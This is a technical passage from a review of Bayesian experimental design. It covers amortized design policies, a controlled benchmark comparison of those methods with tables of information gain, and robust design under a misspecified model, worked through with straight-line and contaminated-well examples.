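After τ steps, h_τ is known and the first term is fixed. The best policy for the remaining experiments then depends only on the posterior given h_τ, not on the policy that produced the data. Step-DAD first trains an ordinary DAD policy and uses it for τ experiments, then fits the posterior and retrains the network on rollouts that start from it. The contrastive bound suits this stage because it needs only samples from the posterior, not a formula for it. The experimenter can repeat the update several times, with diminishing returns.

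This moves some computation back into the experiment, but Hedman and colleagues report that a little extra training often brings most of the benefit, with far less computation than the traditional loop. Retraining can repair a policy when the data are unlike those it was trained on, but not a wrong likelihood, because the new rollouts and the posterior both come from the same model.

### Learning to use the data as well

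DAD does not produce a posterior at the end of the experiment. Several newer methods train the design policy together with a second network that uses the data. The simplest version, the joint variational posterior, applies the Barber–Agakov bound to the whole history. A network q(θ|h_T) learns to approximate the final posterior while the policy learns to collect data that raise the bound. Unlike DAD's objective, this bound has no built-in upper limit. *TestBED* traces the approach to the group's earlier work on single experiments, and *Variational Sequential Optimal Experimental Design using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines a learned posterior with reinforcement learning.

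ALINE, which Daolang Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, puts both tasks into one Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. One output chooses the next design from a set of candidates and another gives the posterior. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning*, who reuse ALINE's training scheme, give the reward for each experiment as

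R_t = log q(θ|h_t) − log q(θ|h_(t−1))

If the network gives the true target a probability of 0.25 before an experiment and 0.5 after it, the reward is 1 bit. A separate loss trains the posterior output after every experiment, because a poor approximation at any step would produce misleading rewards. The target can be a future prediction instead of a parameter.

*JADAI* (Bracher, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2026) jointly trains one network to summarise the history, one to choose the design, and one to produce the posterior. The last is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into samples by removing the noise in stages and can represent posteriors with several peaks. Training rewards each experiment for how much it reduces the posterior network's error. When these reductions are added up, the intermediate errors would normally cancel, leaving only the final error. *JADAI* treats the previous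 error in each reduction as a constant when calculating gradients, so the networks learn from the errors at every step.

Bracher and colleagues acknowledge that this flexibility means JADAI's objective is no longer a lower bound on EIG, because a diffusion model's training error is not a log probability. To keep training manageable, they also stop gradients from flowing back through the summary the policy uses to choose each design. Training therefore credits an early design for what its data add to later posteriors, but not for its influence on later designs. They report that JADAI matched or beat existing methods on standard test problems.

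If the data serve a known decision, the second network can choose an action instead. This is how *TestBED* describes ActionBED, the method behind the paper on scoring rules and actions mentioned earlier. At the end of each rollout, an action network maps the history to an action, and it is trained together with the design policy to raise the resulting utility. This removes the marginal likelihood from the problem. The experimenter could achieve the utility of any action network, so its average cannot exceed the value of acting perfectly on the same data. The joint variational posterior is a special case in which the action is to report a distribution and the utility is Bernardo's logarithmic reward.

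In the earlier example of the doctor who repeats a weak test up to three times, the first test has no value by itself. ActionBED scores only the final decision, so it can credit the first test for its contribution to that decision. If tests have a cost, the policy can also learn to stop after the first negative, since treatment is justified only if all three tests are positive. This cuts the average number of tests per patient from three to about 1.3 without changing any decisions.

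Phillips, Kerrigan and Rainforth (2026), in *Bayesian Experimental Design via Score Matching*, keep EIG as the objective but do part of the computation before training any policy. Gradient ascent needs only the gradient of the log marginal likelihood with respect to the designs and outcomes, not the marginal likelihood itself. This gradient is called the score, and is unrelated to scoring rules. The marginal likelihood of a given history is the same whichever policy produced it, so a network can learn the score once and reuse it for every policy. DAD instead needs contrastive samples at every training step of every policy. Once the score is learned, training several policies and keeping the best takes little extra computation, and Phillips and colleagues found that this selection can improve the results.

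### Constraints and prior knowledge

A policy is trained for the rules used in its simulations, but the real experiment may have different ones. For example, a moving sensor may be able to travel only a short distance between readings, or the budget may shrink halfway through. Blocking the forbidden designs is not enough, because it leads to histories that did not occur in training. In *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) return to the equation that Huan and Marzouk used. They include the remaining budget or the last position in the state and solve the equation approximately during the experiment.

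COPEx, the method of Guo and colleagues, builds a tree of possible futures. From the current state it considers a design, samples a few possible outcomes, considers a further design for each, and so on for a few steps. With three outcomes per design and two further steps, the tree has 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 designs to choose. COPEx optimises all of them together under the constraints, runs only the first, and builds a new tree when the real outcome arrives. Updating the belief at every branch would normally take far too long, so Guo and colleagues train a posterior network beforehand, along with an ordinary policy that suggests starting points for the search. They report much more informative experiments than existing methods under constraints, with modest extra computation. The tree extends only a few steps ahead, so the search can still miss an experiment whose benefit comes later.

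Experimenters may also know something that the training prior left out. For example, a clinician may have read a pilot study, or a psychologist may have data from earlier participants. Zhao and colleagues built IMBUE, a Transformer policy that accepts both prior beliefs and earlier data without retraining. The user describes a belief about each parameter as a histogram, and a separate network compresses the data from each earlier run into a single vector. The policy takes the histograms and vectors as input along with the current history.

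Such knowledge can be wrong, and a policy that always relied on it could do worse than one without it. IMBUE therefore has a filter that compares each piece of knowledge with the outcomes observed so far and excludes it if they seem inconsistent. The true target is known in simulated training, so Zhao and colleagues could label each piece as reliable or not. A histogram counts as reliable if it gives the correct interval more probability than a uniform one. During training, 70% of the earlier runs came from targets similar to the current one and 30% from unrelated targets.

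On four test problems, reliable outside knowledge sped up the early part of the experiment, while unreliable knowledge left performance close to that of a policy that used none. The filter has nothing to compare before the first outcome arrives, so IMBUE ignores all outside knowledge when choosing the first experiment.

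## Which design methods do best under equal conditions?

Most papers on design policies report that a new method outperformed older ones, but their results are hard to combine because research groups use different versions of the test problems, different networks and different amounts of computing time. In November 2026, Gavin Kerrigan, Marcel Hedman, Sahel Iqbal and Tom Rainforth of the University of Oxford released *TestBED*, an open-source toolkit that runs the main methods on the same problems. They used it for what they believe is the largest controlled comparison so far.

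### Eight simulated experiments

| Problem | What the experimenter chooses | What is unknown | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location finding | Where to put a sensor | Positions of two hidden sources | 30 |
| Money now or later | A sum today, and the delay before a larger sum | How fast a person discounts the future, and how erratic their choices are | 20 |
| Consumer preference | Two baskets of goods to compare | The person's tastes and sensitivity | 10 |
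| Drug study | When to take a blood sample | Absorption rate, elimination rate and volume | 10 |
| Enzyme reaction | Concentration of the chemical that the enzyme acts on | Top speed, and the concentration that gives half of it | 20 |
| Pendulum | Torque (twisting force) | Mass and length | 50 |
| Cart and pole | Push on the cart | Two masses and the pole's length | 50 |
| Double pendulum | Torque at each of two joints | Two masses and two lengths | 50 |

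In location finding, two sources lie on a plane, and each of their four coordinates has a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1. A source at distance d adds about 1/d² to the signal, on top of a constant background of 0.1. The sensor reports the logarithm of the total, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. Because the signal follows an inverse square law, a reading with one source gives the distance to within about 25%, which is 0.25 at distance 1 and 0.025 at distance 0.1. An experimenter who uses early readings to move the sensor closer therefore learns far more from the later ones.

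The pendulum problems require planning for a different reason. When a pendulum hangs at rest, its response to a torque depends only on its mass times the square of its length, so no single push can separate mass from length. The policy has to set the pendulum swinging first, which takes several steps because only weak torques are allowed. Likewise, the mass of the pole on the cart has no effect on the motion until the pole leaves the vertical.

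The researchers compared five ways of training a policy: DAD, RL-BOED, ALINE, the joint variational posterior and ActionBED. All used the same attention-based policy network with about 650,000 parameters, except ALINE, which needs its own architecture and was given one of similar size. Each method trained for 12 hours on the same type of chip, five times from different random starts. The baselines were random designs and static designs, in which the whole sequence is optimised before any data arrive.

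To score a policy, they simulated 2,048 complete sequences and compared each with a billion contrastive samples from the prior. Using that many samples raises the lower bound's maximum possible value to 20.7 nats. The upper and lower bounds are then nearly equal on most problems, so the scores are much more precise than earlier published ones.

### Scores

The table gives the lower bound on total EIG in nats, averaged over the five runs. ActionBED needs a loss function, and it appears twice because we list results for two. The first is the squared error of a prediction of the target. The second sums the logarithms of the squared errors, so cutting an error from 0.1 to 0.01 counts as much as cutting it from 1 to 0.1. In the two problems about people's choices, ActionBED predicts the logarithm of the target.

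| Problem | Random | Static | DAD | Joint posterior | ALINE | RL-BOED | ActionBED, squared error | ActionBED, combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location finding | 8.30 | 8.87 | 14.33 | 17.85 | 14.69 | 12.19 | 12.00 | 18.56 |
| Money now or later | 2.06 | 2.57 | 4.81 | 4.61 | 4.50 | 4.23 | 3.37 | 4.71 |
| Consumer preference | 9.70 | 11.25 | 12.64 | 14.32 | 14.66 | 14.94 | 15.77 | 13.64 |
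| Drug study | 3.37 | 4.05 | 4.08 | 4.04 | 3.81 | 4.01 | 2.75 | 3.71 |
| Enzyme reaction | 4.98 | 5.98 | 6.01 | 5.91 | 5.98 | 5.95 | 5.63 | 5.49 |
| Pendulum | 2.34 | 3.98 | 3.95 | 3.89 | 2.63 | 3.89 | 3.94 | 3.96 |
| Cart and pole | 4.73 | 7.15 | 7.19 | 7.05 | 4.74 | 6.89 | 6.72 | 6.73 |
| Double pendulum | 8.47 | 12.31 | 12.05 | 11.57 | 8.07 | 11.59 | 11.33 | 11.25 |

No method does best on every problem. DAD has the highest average on four problems, but only by a small margin on each. The large differences are in location finding, where ActionBED with the combined loss gains 18.56 nats and static designs gain 8.87. If the gain were spread evenly over the four coordinates, 18.56 nats would narrow each standard deviation about a hundredfold, and 8.87 nats about ninefold.

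On the last five problems, static designs match or nearly match the best trained policy. A static design is itself a policy, so the best possible policy can't do worse. Where static designs score higher, as in the double pendulum, either training didn't reach the best possible policy or the difference is noise. Adapting probably adds so little in the mechanical problems because the priors are narrow. They already give each mass and length to within about 10%, so the best pushes hardly depend on the data. Anyone who tests a new adaptive method only on these problems will have trouble distinguishing it from a static design.

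ALINE did well on the problems about people's choices but poorly on the mechanical ones. It gained less information than random designs on the double pendulum and about the same on the cart and pole. Its data also gave worse predictions than data from random designs on all three mechanical problems. The researchers suggest two reasons. ALINE picks each design from a finite list of random candidates, which may exclude the best choice when designs vary continuously. Its training formula also credits each design only with its immediate reward, so the policy is greedy and has little incentive to spend several steps building up a swing. The researchers' version of ALINE scored 8.92 nats on the original paper's location problem, against the published 8.91, so a faulty copy is unlikely to explain the poor results.

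The joint variational posterior, which researchers rarely include as a baseline, came second on location finding. Its result depends on the learned posterior. In a separate test on the money problem, the first posterior gave some probability to negative discount rates, which the prior rules out. Restricting it to positive rates raised the policy's EIG from 4.33 to 4.56 nats. On most problems, a single bell-shaped curve gave similar EIG to a more flexible mixture of ten, and it often had a lower prediction error. By the end of a long sequence, the true posterior is often concentrated enough for one curve to fit it.

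### Information and prediction error

The second measure in *TestBED* is prediction error. After training each policy, the researchers froze it, generated new data with it, and trained a new small network to predict the target from those data. They did this even for ActionBED, which has its own prediction network. *Action-BED* had reported that predictions get much worse when a network trained alongside one policy is given another policy's data, so using a new network makes the comparison fairer, though slightly harsh on ActionBED.

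The methods rank differently by EIG than by prediction error. The table shows two of the problems. Errors in the consumer problem are on the logarithmic scale.

| Method | Drug study: EIG | Drug study: squared error | Consumer preference: EIG | Consumer preference: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.37 | 0.94 | 9.70 | 1.86 |
| Static | 4.05 | 0.62 | 11.25 | 0.53 |
| DAD | 4.08 | 0.73 | 12.64 | 0.31 |
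| ALINE | 3.81 | 0.48 | 14.66 | 0.86 |
| RL-BOED | 4.01 | 0.72 | 14.94 | 0.53 |
| ActionBED, squared error | 2.75 | 0.49 | 15.77 | 0.05 |
| ActionBED, combined loss | 3.71 | 0.39 | 13.64 | 0.18 |

In the drug study, ActionBED trained on squared error gained less information than random sampling but had about half the prediction error. The units probably explain this. The volume is about 20, the absorption rate about 1 and the elimination rate about 0.1, so nearly all the squared error comes from the volume. A policy can lower it by ignoring the two rates, which count as much as the volume in EIG. The effect was more extreme in the consumer problem, where ActionBED gained only 5.50 nats, far less than random designs, when it predicted the target on its original scale. Predicting the logarithm instead gave the highest score of any method.

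Surprisingly, the policy trained on the combined loss had a lower squared error in the drug study than the one trained on squared error. Training on a measure therefore does not guarantee the best result on it. The prediction errors also depend on how well one small network can predict from each policy's data, so a high error does not prove that the data lack the information needed for accurate predictions.

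### Telling the network which step it is on

Early policies, including the original DAD, processed each experiment separately and summed the results. Newer ones use attention, and many also receive a time embedding, a list of learned numbers that identifies the current step. Papers had adopted these changes without measuring their effect separately. The researchers measured it on location finding by changing only the policy network.

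| Method | Attention, with step | Attention, without | Summing, with step | Summing, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAD | 14.33 | 5.65 | 15.42 | 12.05 |
| ActionBED, combined loss | 18.56 | 9.42 | 15.82 | 9.58 |
| RL-BOED | 12.19 | 12.12 | 12.02 | 12.06 |

Without the step number, DAD with attention gained less information than random designs. With it, DAD gained 14.33 nats. The step number also roughly doubled ActionBED's score, and the true figure may be higher still, since its upper bound is 20.03. DAD did best with the older summing network plus the step number, a combination nobody seems to have tried before. That network has only about 11,000 parameters, against 663,000 for the attention network.

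The step matters because the number of experiments is fixed in advance, and the value of an experiment depends on how many remain. In the earlier two-hidden-bits problem, reading one bit is the best choice when two experiments remain, but the direct test is better when only one remains, even if the beliefs are the same. This is why the value V_t in the equation for planning backwards has the subscript t. In general, no rule that uses only current beliefs is best at every step.

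A policy could work out the step by counting the experiments in its history, so the time embedding adds no new information. But counting is hard for some networks. For example, a network that averages over its inputs gets nearly the same average from five similar results as from ten.

RL-BOED gained almost nothing from the step number. The researchers think its training, which rewards every experiment and uses extra networks to predict future rewards, may already account for timing. They ran this test on only one problem, so the size of the effect on other problems is unknown.

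### Contrastive samples or training steps

DAD probably did better with the smaller network because its training score, the contrastive bound, has a ceiling. With the 2,000 contrastive samples used in the main comparison, the ceiling is 7.6 nats, and both of DAD's networks came close to it within the first of the 12 hours.

At that point the score hardly distinguishes a good policy from a better one. When a sequence of data yields 14 nats, only about one prior draw in a million explains the data as well as the true target does. A set of 2,000 draws will usually contain no such draw, so the score is close to 7.6, almost the same as for data that yield 16 nats. ActionBED's loss has no such upper limit, and the policy with attention kept improving throughout training.

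Using more contrastive samples (a larger L) raises the maximum value the training objective can take but slows each training step. To measure this trade-off, the researchers trained DAD on location finding for three hours with different values of L.

| Contrastive samples, L | Ceiling on the training score (nats) | Average training steps in three hours | EIG of the trained policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
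| 256 | 5.5 | 28,356 | 12.57 |
| 512 | 6.2 | 28,778 | 12.90 |
| 1,024 | 6.9 | 27,448 | 13.68 |
| 2,048 | 7.6 | 24,955 | 13.98 |
| 4,096 | 8.3 | 20,571 | 14.62 |
| 8,192 | 9.0 | 15,370 | 14.50 |
| 16,384 | 9.7 | 10,217 | 14.60 |

Up to about 1,000 samples, extra samples hardly slow training, so a small L saves almost no time. Results are level from 4,096 samples upwards, even though the largest L allows only half as many training steps. Using too few samples lowered the result by about 2 nats. Longer training did not make up for the low ceiling set by a small L. The 12-hour run with 2,000 samples reached 14.33 nats, no better than three hours with 4,096. The best L will depend on the problem and the budget.

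This result also affects the main comparison, because the methods used different values of L. DAD trained with 2,000 contrastive samples, the static designs with 4,096 or 8,192, and RL-BOED with 100,000. The static designs had a further advantage because the researchers optimised them from five starting points in each run and kept the best. On the double pendulum, where the EIG is about 12 nats, the training ceiling was 7.6 nats for DAD and 9.0 for the static designs, which may explain the static designs' narrow lead there.

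### Earlier comparisons

These effects are large enough to overturn published rankings. *ALINE* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reported 8.91 nats for its own method on location finding, 7.70 for RL-BOED and 7.33 for DAD. It used one source instead of two, with a uniform prior on a square. DAD used a small summing network without the step number, while ALINE used a Transformer and trained for about three times as long. On the consumer problem, Huang and colleagues could not get DAD to converge, so they copied its score from an earlier paper. In the Oxford comparison, ALINE and DAD scored about the same on location finding, and DAD scored higher than ALINE when its summing network received the step number.

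Papers can still disagree when they match the networks. *Action-BED*, published in June 2026, used matched architectures with time embeddings. In its main results on location finding, from a single training run per method, ALINE had the lowest squared error, at 0.002 against 0.006 for ActionBED trained on squared error. *TestBED* found the reverse, with 0.051 for ALINE and 0.009 for ActionBED. One difference is that ALINE's training in the earlier paper took about 49 hours on an older chip, but neither paper isolates the cause. In both papers, ActionBED with the combined loss gains the most information on location finding, and ALINE does badly on the pendulum.

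The researchers who ran the Oxford comparison have a stake in its results. Rainforth helped develop DAD and ActionBED, and he and Kerrigan worked on the version of the joint variational posterior that the benchmark follows. ALINE and RL-BOED came from other groups. The researchers used the original settings where they could, published their code, and report that their version of RL-BOED matches or exceeds the published scores. But they replaced RL-BOED's learning algorithm with one that takes less computation, and enlarged ALINE from about 98,000 parameters to 1.15 million. ALINE's developers might have tuned the larger network differently.

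The comparison also omits the traditional loop that recomputes the posterior after every result, and newer methods such as Step-DAD and JADAI. In all eight problems, the simulated outcomes came from the model the policies had trained on, an advantage that real experiments can't guarantee.

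## What happens when the model is wrong?

EIG is an average over outcomes that the model predicts, so it is only as good as those predictions. A model is misspecified when no value of the target makes it match reality. Rainforth and colleagues argue that experimental design is especially sensitive to misspecification because the experimenter uses the model both to gather the data and to interpret them. An analyst with a poor model and a varied data set can plot the data, notice the mismatch and try another model. If the poor model also determined what to measure, the experimenter may not have collected the data that would reveal the mismatch.

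Suppose well 3 is the polluted one and the town believes its laboratory never makes errors. The laboratory wrongly reports that the mixture of wells 1 and 2 is positive, so the town gives wells 3 and 4 a probability of zero. It then tests well 1, gets a correct negative, and becomes certain that well 2 is polluted. Every further test then has an EIG of 0, including a test of well 2 alone, which would come back negative.

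If the town had assumed a 10% error rate, the same two reports would have left well 2 with a probability of 75% and the others with 8.3% each. A test of well 2 would have had an EIG of 0.41 bits, and a negative result would have returned all four wells to 25%. Bayes' rule only moves probability between possibilities in the model, and the error-free model did not include laboratory errors.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

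Suppose an experimenter fits the straight line y = a + bx + noise to readings at points x between −1 and 1. The intercept, the slope and the noise all have variance 1, as in the earlier example. In reality the average reading at x is x². For n readings, the formula for linear models with normal noise becomes

EIG = ½ ln[ (1 + n)(1 + Σx²) − (Σx)² ]

If all the readings except one are fixed, the bracket is a quadratic in that reading's x, and the coefficient of x² is (1 + n) − 1 = n. Since n is positive, the quadratic curves upwards and is highest at an end of the range. The same is true of every reading, so they all belong at −1 or 1. The bracket is then (1 + n)² − (Σx)², which is largest when the readings are split evenly between the ends. With ten readings, the best design has an EIG of ½ ln 121 = 2.40 nats, compared with 2.01 for evenly spaced readings.

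A different prior can change how many readings go to each end, but it can't move any of them away from the ends. The EIG of one more reading at x rises with the current variance of the line's height at x, which is an upward-curving quadratic in x. An experimenter who chooses each reading after seeing the last one will therefore always take the next one at an end.

The true curve has a height of 1 at both ends, so the fitted line is flat at 1, even at x = 0, where the true height is 0. After ten readings, the experimenter's estimate of the height there is 0.91 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.30. After 100 readings, it is 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the true height is about ten standard deviations away.

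Readings at the ends can't reveal the mistake, however many there are. A straight line can pass through any two heights, so the readings scatter around it just as the model predicts. Readings in the middle would reveal the curve, but after 100 readings the EIG is 0.0098 nats for another reading at an end and 0.0049 nats for one in the middle.

Evenly spaced readings help even an experimenter who never notices that the relationship is curved. With many such readings, the best straight line is flat at a height of 1/3 and has a mean squared error of 0.089 over the range. The line at height 1 has an error of 0.533, six times as large.

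### Adaptive experiments that get stuck

Rainforth and colleagues report that adaptive experiments occasionally fail catastrophically by choosing nearly the same design repeatedly. They add that heuristic designs can be better when nobody can build an accurate model. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) analyses the problem for linear models. Adaptive selection produces an unrepresentative sample, which can keep the estimates from converging to the right values, and the bias grows as the model becomes more misspecified.

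Occasional bad readings can cause similar trouble. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) simulated a search for two hidden objects on a plane. When the model was right, the standard method clustered its measurements around both objects. When some readings were corrupted, it explored poorly and failed to locate the objects.

### Searching for the model's mistakes

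A larger choice of designs makes misspecification more dangerous. Saravanan, Knowles and colleagues (2026), in *DiffBED*, split EIG into the information that an experiment really offers and the errors of the model:

EIG(ξ) = true EIG(ξ) + M(ξ) + H[p(y|ξ)] − H[p_true(y|ξ)]

The true EIG uses the real probabilities of the outcomes. M(ξ) measures overconfidence as the outcome's true entropy given the target minus its entropy under the model, averaged over the prior.

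Suppose the town believes that all its tests are error-free, but the laboratory gets mixtures wrong 10% of the time. Under the town's model, the mixed test has an EIG of 1 bit, made up of a true EIG of 0.531 and an overconfidence term of 0.469. The remaining difference is zero because positive and negative reports are equally likely with or without the laboratory's errors. Testing a single well would yield 0.811 bits, but the town chooses the mixed test because it overestimates that test's EIG. Saravanan and colleagues argue that the last two terms usually do little to offset M, so a search for the highest EIG tends to favour designs where the model is overconfident.

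In one simulated experiment, an eyewitness looks at four pictures of faces and ranks the two most like a suspect. The likelihood came from a neural network that measures how similar two faces are. Gradient ascent on expected information gain (EIG) produced pictures of pixel noise. The model predicted confident rankings of these pictures, but no real witness could rank them reliably. The estimated EIG was high throughout, while the similarity between the inferred face and the true one stayed near zero.

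DiffBED, their remedy, adds a reward for realistic designs:

U(ξ) = α EIG(ξ) + log p_ref(ξ)

p_ref is a distribution over plausible designs, and α sets the weight given to information relative to realism. The method draws designs at random with probability proportional to p_ref(ξ) exp(α EIG(ξ)) instead of maximising U. For images, p_ref is a diffusion model, and DiffBED shifts each denoising step in the direction that raises EIG.

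Saravanan and colleagues compared DiffBED with five other ways of choosing designs. DiffBED recovered faces and handwritten digits best. In a third task, a simulated shopper rated pictures of shoes one at a time from 1 to 5. A method that picked the highest-EIG picture from 1,000 real ones did slightly better than DiffBED on this task, but DiffBED beat the other four. These pictures have more than 750,000 numbers each, whereas earlier methods had rarely worked on designs with more than about 20.

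They also tested a search for hidden sources in which the model was accurate only inside eight circles. Standard EIG often placed sensors outside the circles and ended with larger errors than random draws from p_ref. Picking the highest-EIG design from 1,000 candidates did worse than picking it from five, because a larger pool contains more designs from the region where the model fails. However, p_ref was centred on the circles in this test, so DiffBED had information about where to trust the model. In general, DiffBED assumes that the model is most reliable for realistic designs. All the participants in these tests were simulated.

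Drawing designs at random would also help in the straight-line example. With α = 1 and a uniform p_ref, the probability density of the first reading's position x is proportional to √(2 + x²), which is only 22% higher at the ends of the range than in the middle. Most readings would fall between the ends and eventually reveal the curve.

### Planning for the worst case

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* treats choosing a design as a game against an opponent. The experimenter picks a design, or a probability distribution over designs. The opponent then replaces the assumed model with the joint distribution of target and outcome that makes the experiment least informative. This distribution must stay within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of the assumed model, because otherwise the opponent could make the outcome independent of the target.

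The solution is a quantity known as Sibson's α-mutual information:

I_α(ξ) = α/(α − 1) × log ∫ ( E[ p(y|θ,ξ)^α ] )^(1/α) dy

E is the average over the prior. The parameter α lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the opponent's limit rises. At α = 1 the formula gives the ordinary EIG, and as α approaches 0 the gain normally goes to zero. Near α = 1 the gain is roughly EIG − ½(1 − α)V, where V is the variance of the log ratio of posterior to prior. Planning for the worst case therefore penalizes variability, much like the penalty Shen and Huan proposed.

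The experimenter's best response also changes the analysis by making the posterior proportional to p(θ) p(y|θ,ξ)^α, which gives the data less weight. With a 10% error rate and α = 0.5, a positive report on the mixture of wells 1 and 2 makes each of them three times as probable as well 3 or well 4, instead of nine times.

The table applies the formula to the town's tests.

| Test | EIG (bits) | I_α with α = 0.5 (bits) |
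|---|---|---|
| Two wells mixed, no errors | 1 | 1 |
| Two wells mixed, 2% errors | 0.859 | 0.644 |
| One well, no errors | 0.811 | 0.678 |
| Two wells mixed, 10% errors | 0.531 | 0.322 |

With 2% errors in the mixture test, the robust criterion ranks the single well higher and EIG ranks the mixture higher. But if the model has no errors in the mixture test, the test is still worth one full bit under the robust criterion for any α. A distribution that allows an outcome with zero probability under the model has infinite Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model, so the opponent can't introduce errors into a test that the town believes is perfect. The robust criterion therefore doesn't protect a town that is wrong to trust its laboratory.

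For linear models, I_α is the ordinary EIG with the noise variance σ² replaced by σ²/α, so for a straight line every reading still goes to an end of the range. More caution, meaning a smaller α, can even make the design worse. Suppose the prior gives the intercept and slope a correlation of 0.5. With two readings, EIG is highest when they are at opposite ends, but I_α with α = 0.5 is highest when both are at x = 1, where they can't separate the intercept from the slope.

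The method did help when the noise model was wrong. In one test, the experimenter assumed normal noise, but the real noise produced extreme values more often. Lowering α from 1 to 0.056 reduced the error of the estimate from 0.257 to 0.247 with optimised designs, and from 0.682 to 0.462 with random ones. Using optimised designs instead of random ones reduced the error more than lowering α did. The other test was an A/B test, which compares the response rates of two versions of a product, and the real counts varied more than the model allowed. The error fell from 0.106 to 0.071. But with α at 0.147 or below, the best design assigned all 100 people to one version. That lowers the average error in the two rates, but it can't show directly which version is better.

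The experimenter has to choose α before seeing any data, and no method exists for adjusting it as data arrive. Estimating the criterion also requires nested sampling. In a regression with ten design variables, directly optimising noisy estimates of the criterion fell short of the best attainable value by 0.282 on average. A method that optimised a distribution over designs, with a penalty for differing from a uniform one, reduced the shortfall to 0.018. So far the approach plans only one experiment at a time.

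Go and Isaac (2022), in *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*, used a similar idea to guard against errors in the prior alone. For sequences of experiments, *Robust Sequential Experimental Design for A/B Testing* (2026) proves a limit on the worst-case error of the estimated difference between two versions.

### Replacing the likelihood

Barlas and colleagues change the way the experimenter learns from data. Generalised Bayesian inference replaces the likelihood with a loss ℓ, which measures how badly a value of the target fits an outcome:

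posterior ∝ p(θ) exp(−ω ℓ(θ,ξ,y))

The learning rate ω controls how strongly the data count. If ℓ is the negative log likelihood and ω is 1, this is Bayes' rule, and a smaller ω gives the weakened posterior of the maximin method. Other losses can discount suspicious readings. Barlas and colleagues mainly use a loss that gives a reading less weight the further it is from the predicted value. The weight is 71% of its maximum at a distance of c, a scale that the user sets, and 32% at 3c.

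The Gibbs expected information gain is a design criterion that averages the divergence of the Gibbs posterior from the prior. The posterior and the average both use the loss, so an outcome that looks like contamination has little influence on either the choice of design or the later analysis.

Barlas and colleagues tested the method on four problems, each with a correct model, with outliers, and with the wrong noise distribution. It helped most against outliers. In the search for hidden objects, it predicted data better than standard design when there were outliers, but no better when only the noise distribution was wrong. Using the robust posterior with designs chosen by ordinary EIG gave worse results than the full method, so the new criterion contributed. In a drug study, the method had the lowest errors in many of the misspecified cases but did worse than standard design when the model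 was right, because it learned more slowly.

The choice of learning rate is a weakness of these tests. In the drug study, the researchers set it to 0.2 because they knew that outliers had a probability of 50%, which a real experimenter wouldn't know. When the model was misspecified, a version that only weakened the likelihood, with the same learning rate, predicted worse as it collected more data. The version that usually did best has three more settings to tune. In linear regression, most methods still took their readings at the extremes, so a loss that resists outliers does not protect against the wrong curve.

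### Putting the doubt into the model

A more direct remedy in the straight-line example is to allow for curvature, using the model y = a + bx + cx² + noise and giving c a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Among designs that use only the ends and the middle, the best way to place ten readings is now four at each end and two at x = 0, which has an EIG of 2.88 nats, against 2.72 for five at each end. If the experimenter is nearly sure that the line is straight and gives c a prior standard deviation of 0.3, the best design is again five readings at each end.

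Adding a Gaussian process to the model lets it represent curves of almost any shape, so the experimenter doesn't have to specify the kind of bend in advance. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* lists a 2025 workshop paper by Alex Forster, Desi Ivanova and Tom Rainforth among the approaches that make the model more flexible in this way. The extra flexibility makes the posterior harder to compute and requires a prior on the size and smoothness of departures from the original model.

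When there are only a few candidate models, the experimenter can average a criterion over them. *Simulated Annealing for Model-Robust Partial Profile Choice Designs in Healthcare Preference Studies* (2026) does this for surveys that ask people to choose between treatments. One model assumes that each feature of a treatment affects the choice separately, and the other allows features to interact. The criterion takes the logarithm of the determinant for each model, divides it by that model's number of parameters, and adds the results. Applied to a straight line and a curve, this criterion also places two of ten readings in the middle. It never places all ten at the ends, because the determinant for the curve would then be zero.

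Huan and colleagues describe a variation by Antony Overstall and James McGree that simulates data from a "designer" model and uses a simpler "fitted" model to determine how useful the data are. Someone who intends to fit a straight line can then choose readings that give a good line even if the true relationship is curved.

Huan and colleagues call such approaches a partial solution at best, because they depend on the experimenter being able to write down a better model. If the true curve were x² − x⁴, it would equal 0 at −1, 0 and 1, and the design with readings at those three points could not distinguish it from a flat line at 0.

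### Setting some readings aside

An experimenter who can't specify an alternative model can take some readings at points chosen at random or spread evenly over the range. For the straight line, moving 20 of 100 readings from the ends to the middle lowers the EIG only from 4.62 to 4.50 nats. The average reading in the middle then differs from the average at the ends by four standard errors, which is enough to reveal the curve. With only ten readings, moving two lowers the EIG by 0.10 nats, but the difference is just 1.3 standard errors, too small to show the curve reliably.

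*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2026) addresses the mismatch between the samples an algorithm selects for training and those the model is later used on. Their method adds a penalty to EIG when the two differ. It needs a reference set of inputs that represents later use, and it doesn't always help. In Barlas and colleagues' drug study, its errors under misspecification were far higher than those of the other methods.

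Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, propose a separate criterion, expected discriminatory information, for experiments meant to detect a failure of the model. It is high when rival models predict different data. If the rivals were a straight line and a curve, for example, it would favour a reading in the middle over one at an end.

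### When somebody else analyses the data

There is a defence of letting a doubtful model choose the data. The probability of a whole history of designs and outcomes is a product over the experiments:

p(h_T|θ) = Π p(ξ_t|h_(t−1)) p(y_t|θ,ξ_t)

The first factor describes how the experimenter picked each design from earlier results. It doesn't contain θ, so it cancels when Bayes' rule divides by the marginal likelihood. The posterior therefore depends on which designs were used but not on why they were chosen. This is a case of the likelihood principle, which holds that the data bear on the target only through the likelihood. Rainforth and colleagues conclude that a later Bayesian analysis with a correct model is safe even if a wrong model chose the designs.

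The straight-line data show the limits of this protection. Suppose a second analyst takes a very large number of readings at the two ends and fits the correct model, which includes the cx² term. The data establish that a + c = 1 but can't separate a from c. The analyst estimates the height at x = 0 as 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.71, a range that includes the true height. The correct model doesn't mislead the analyst, but the data provide very little information about the middle.

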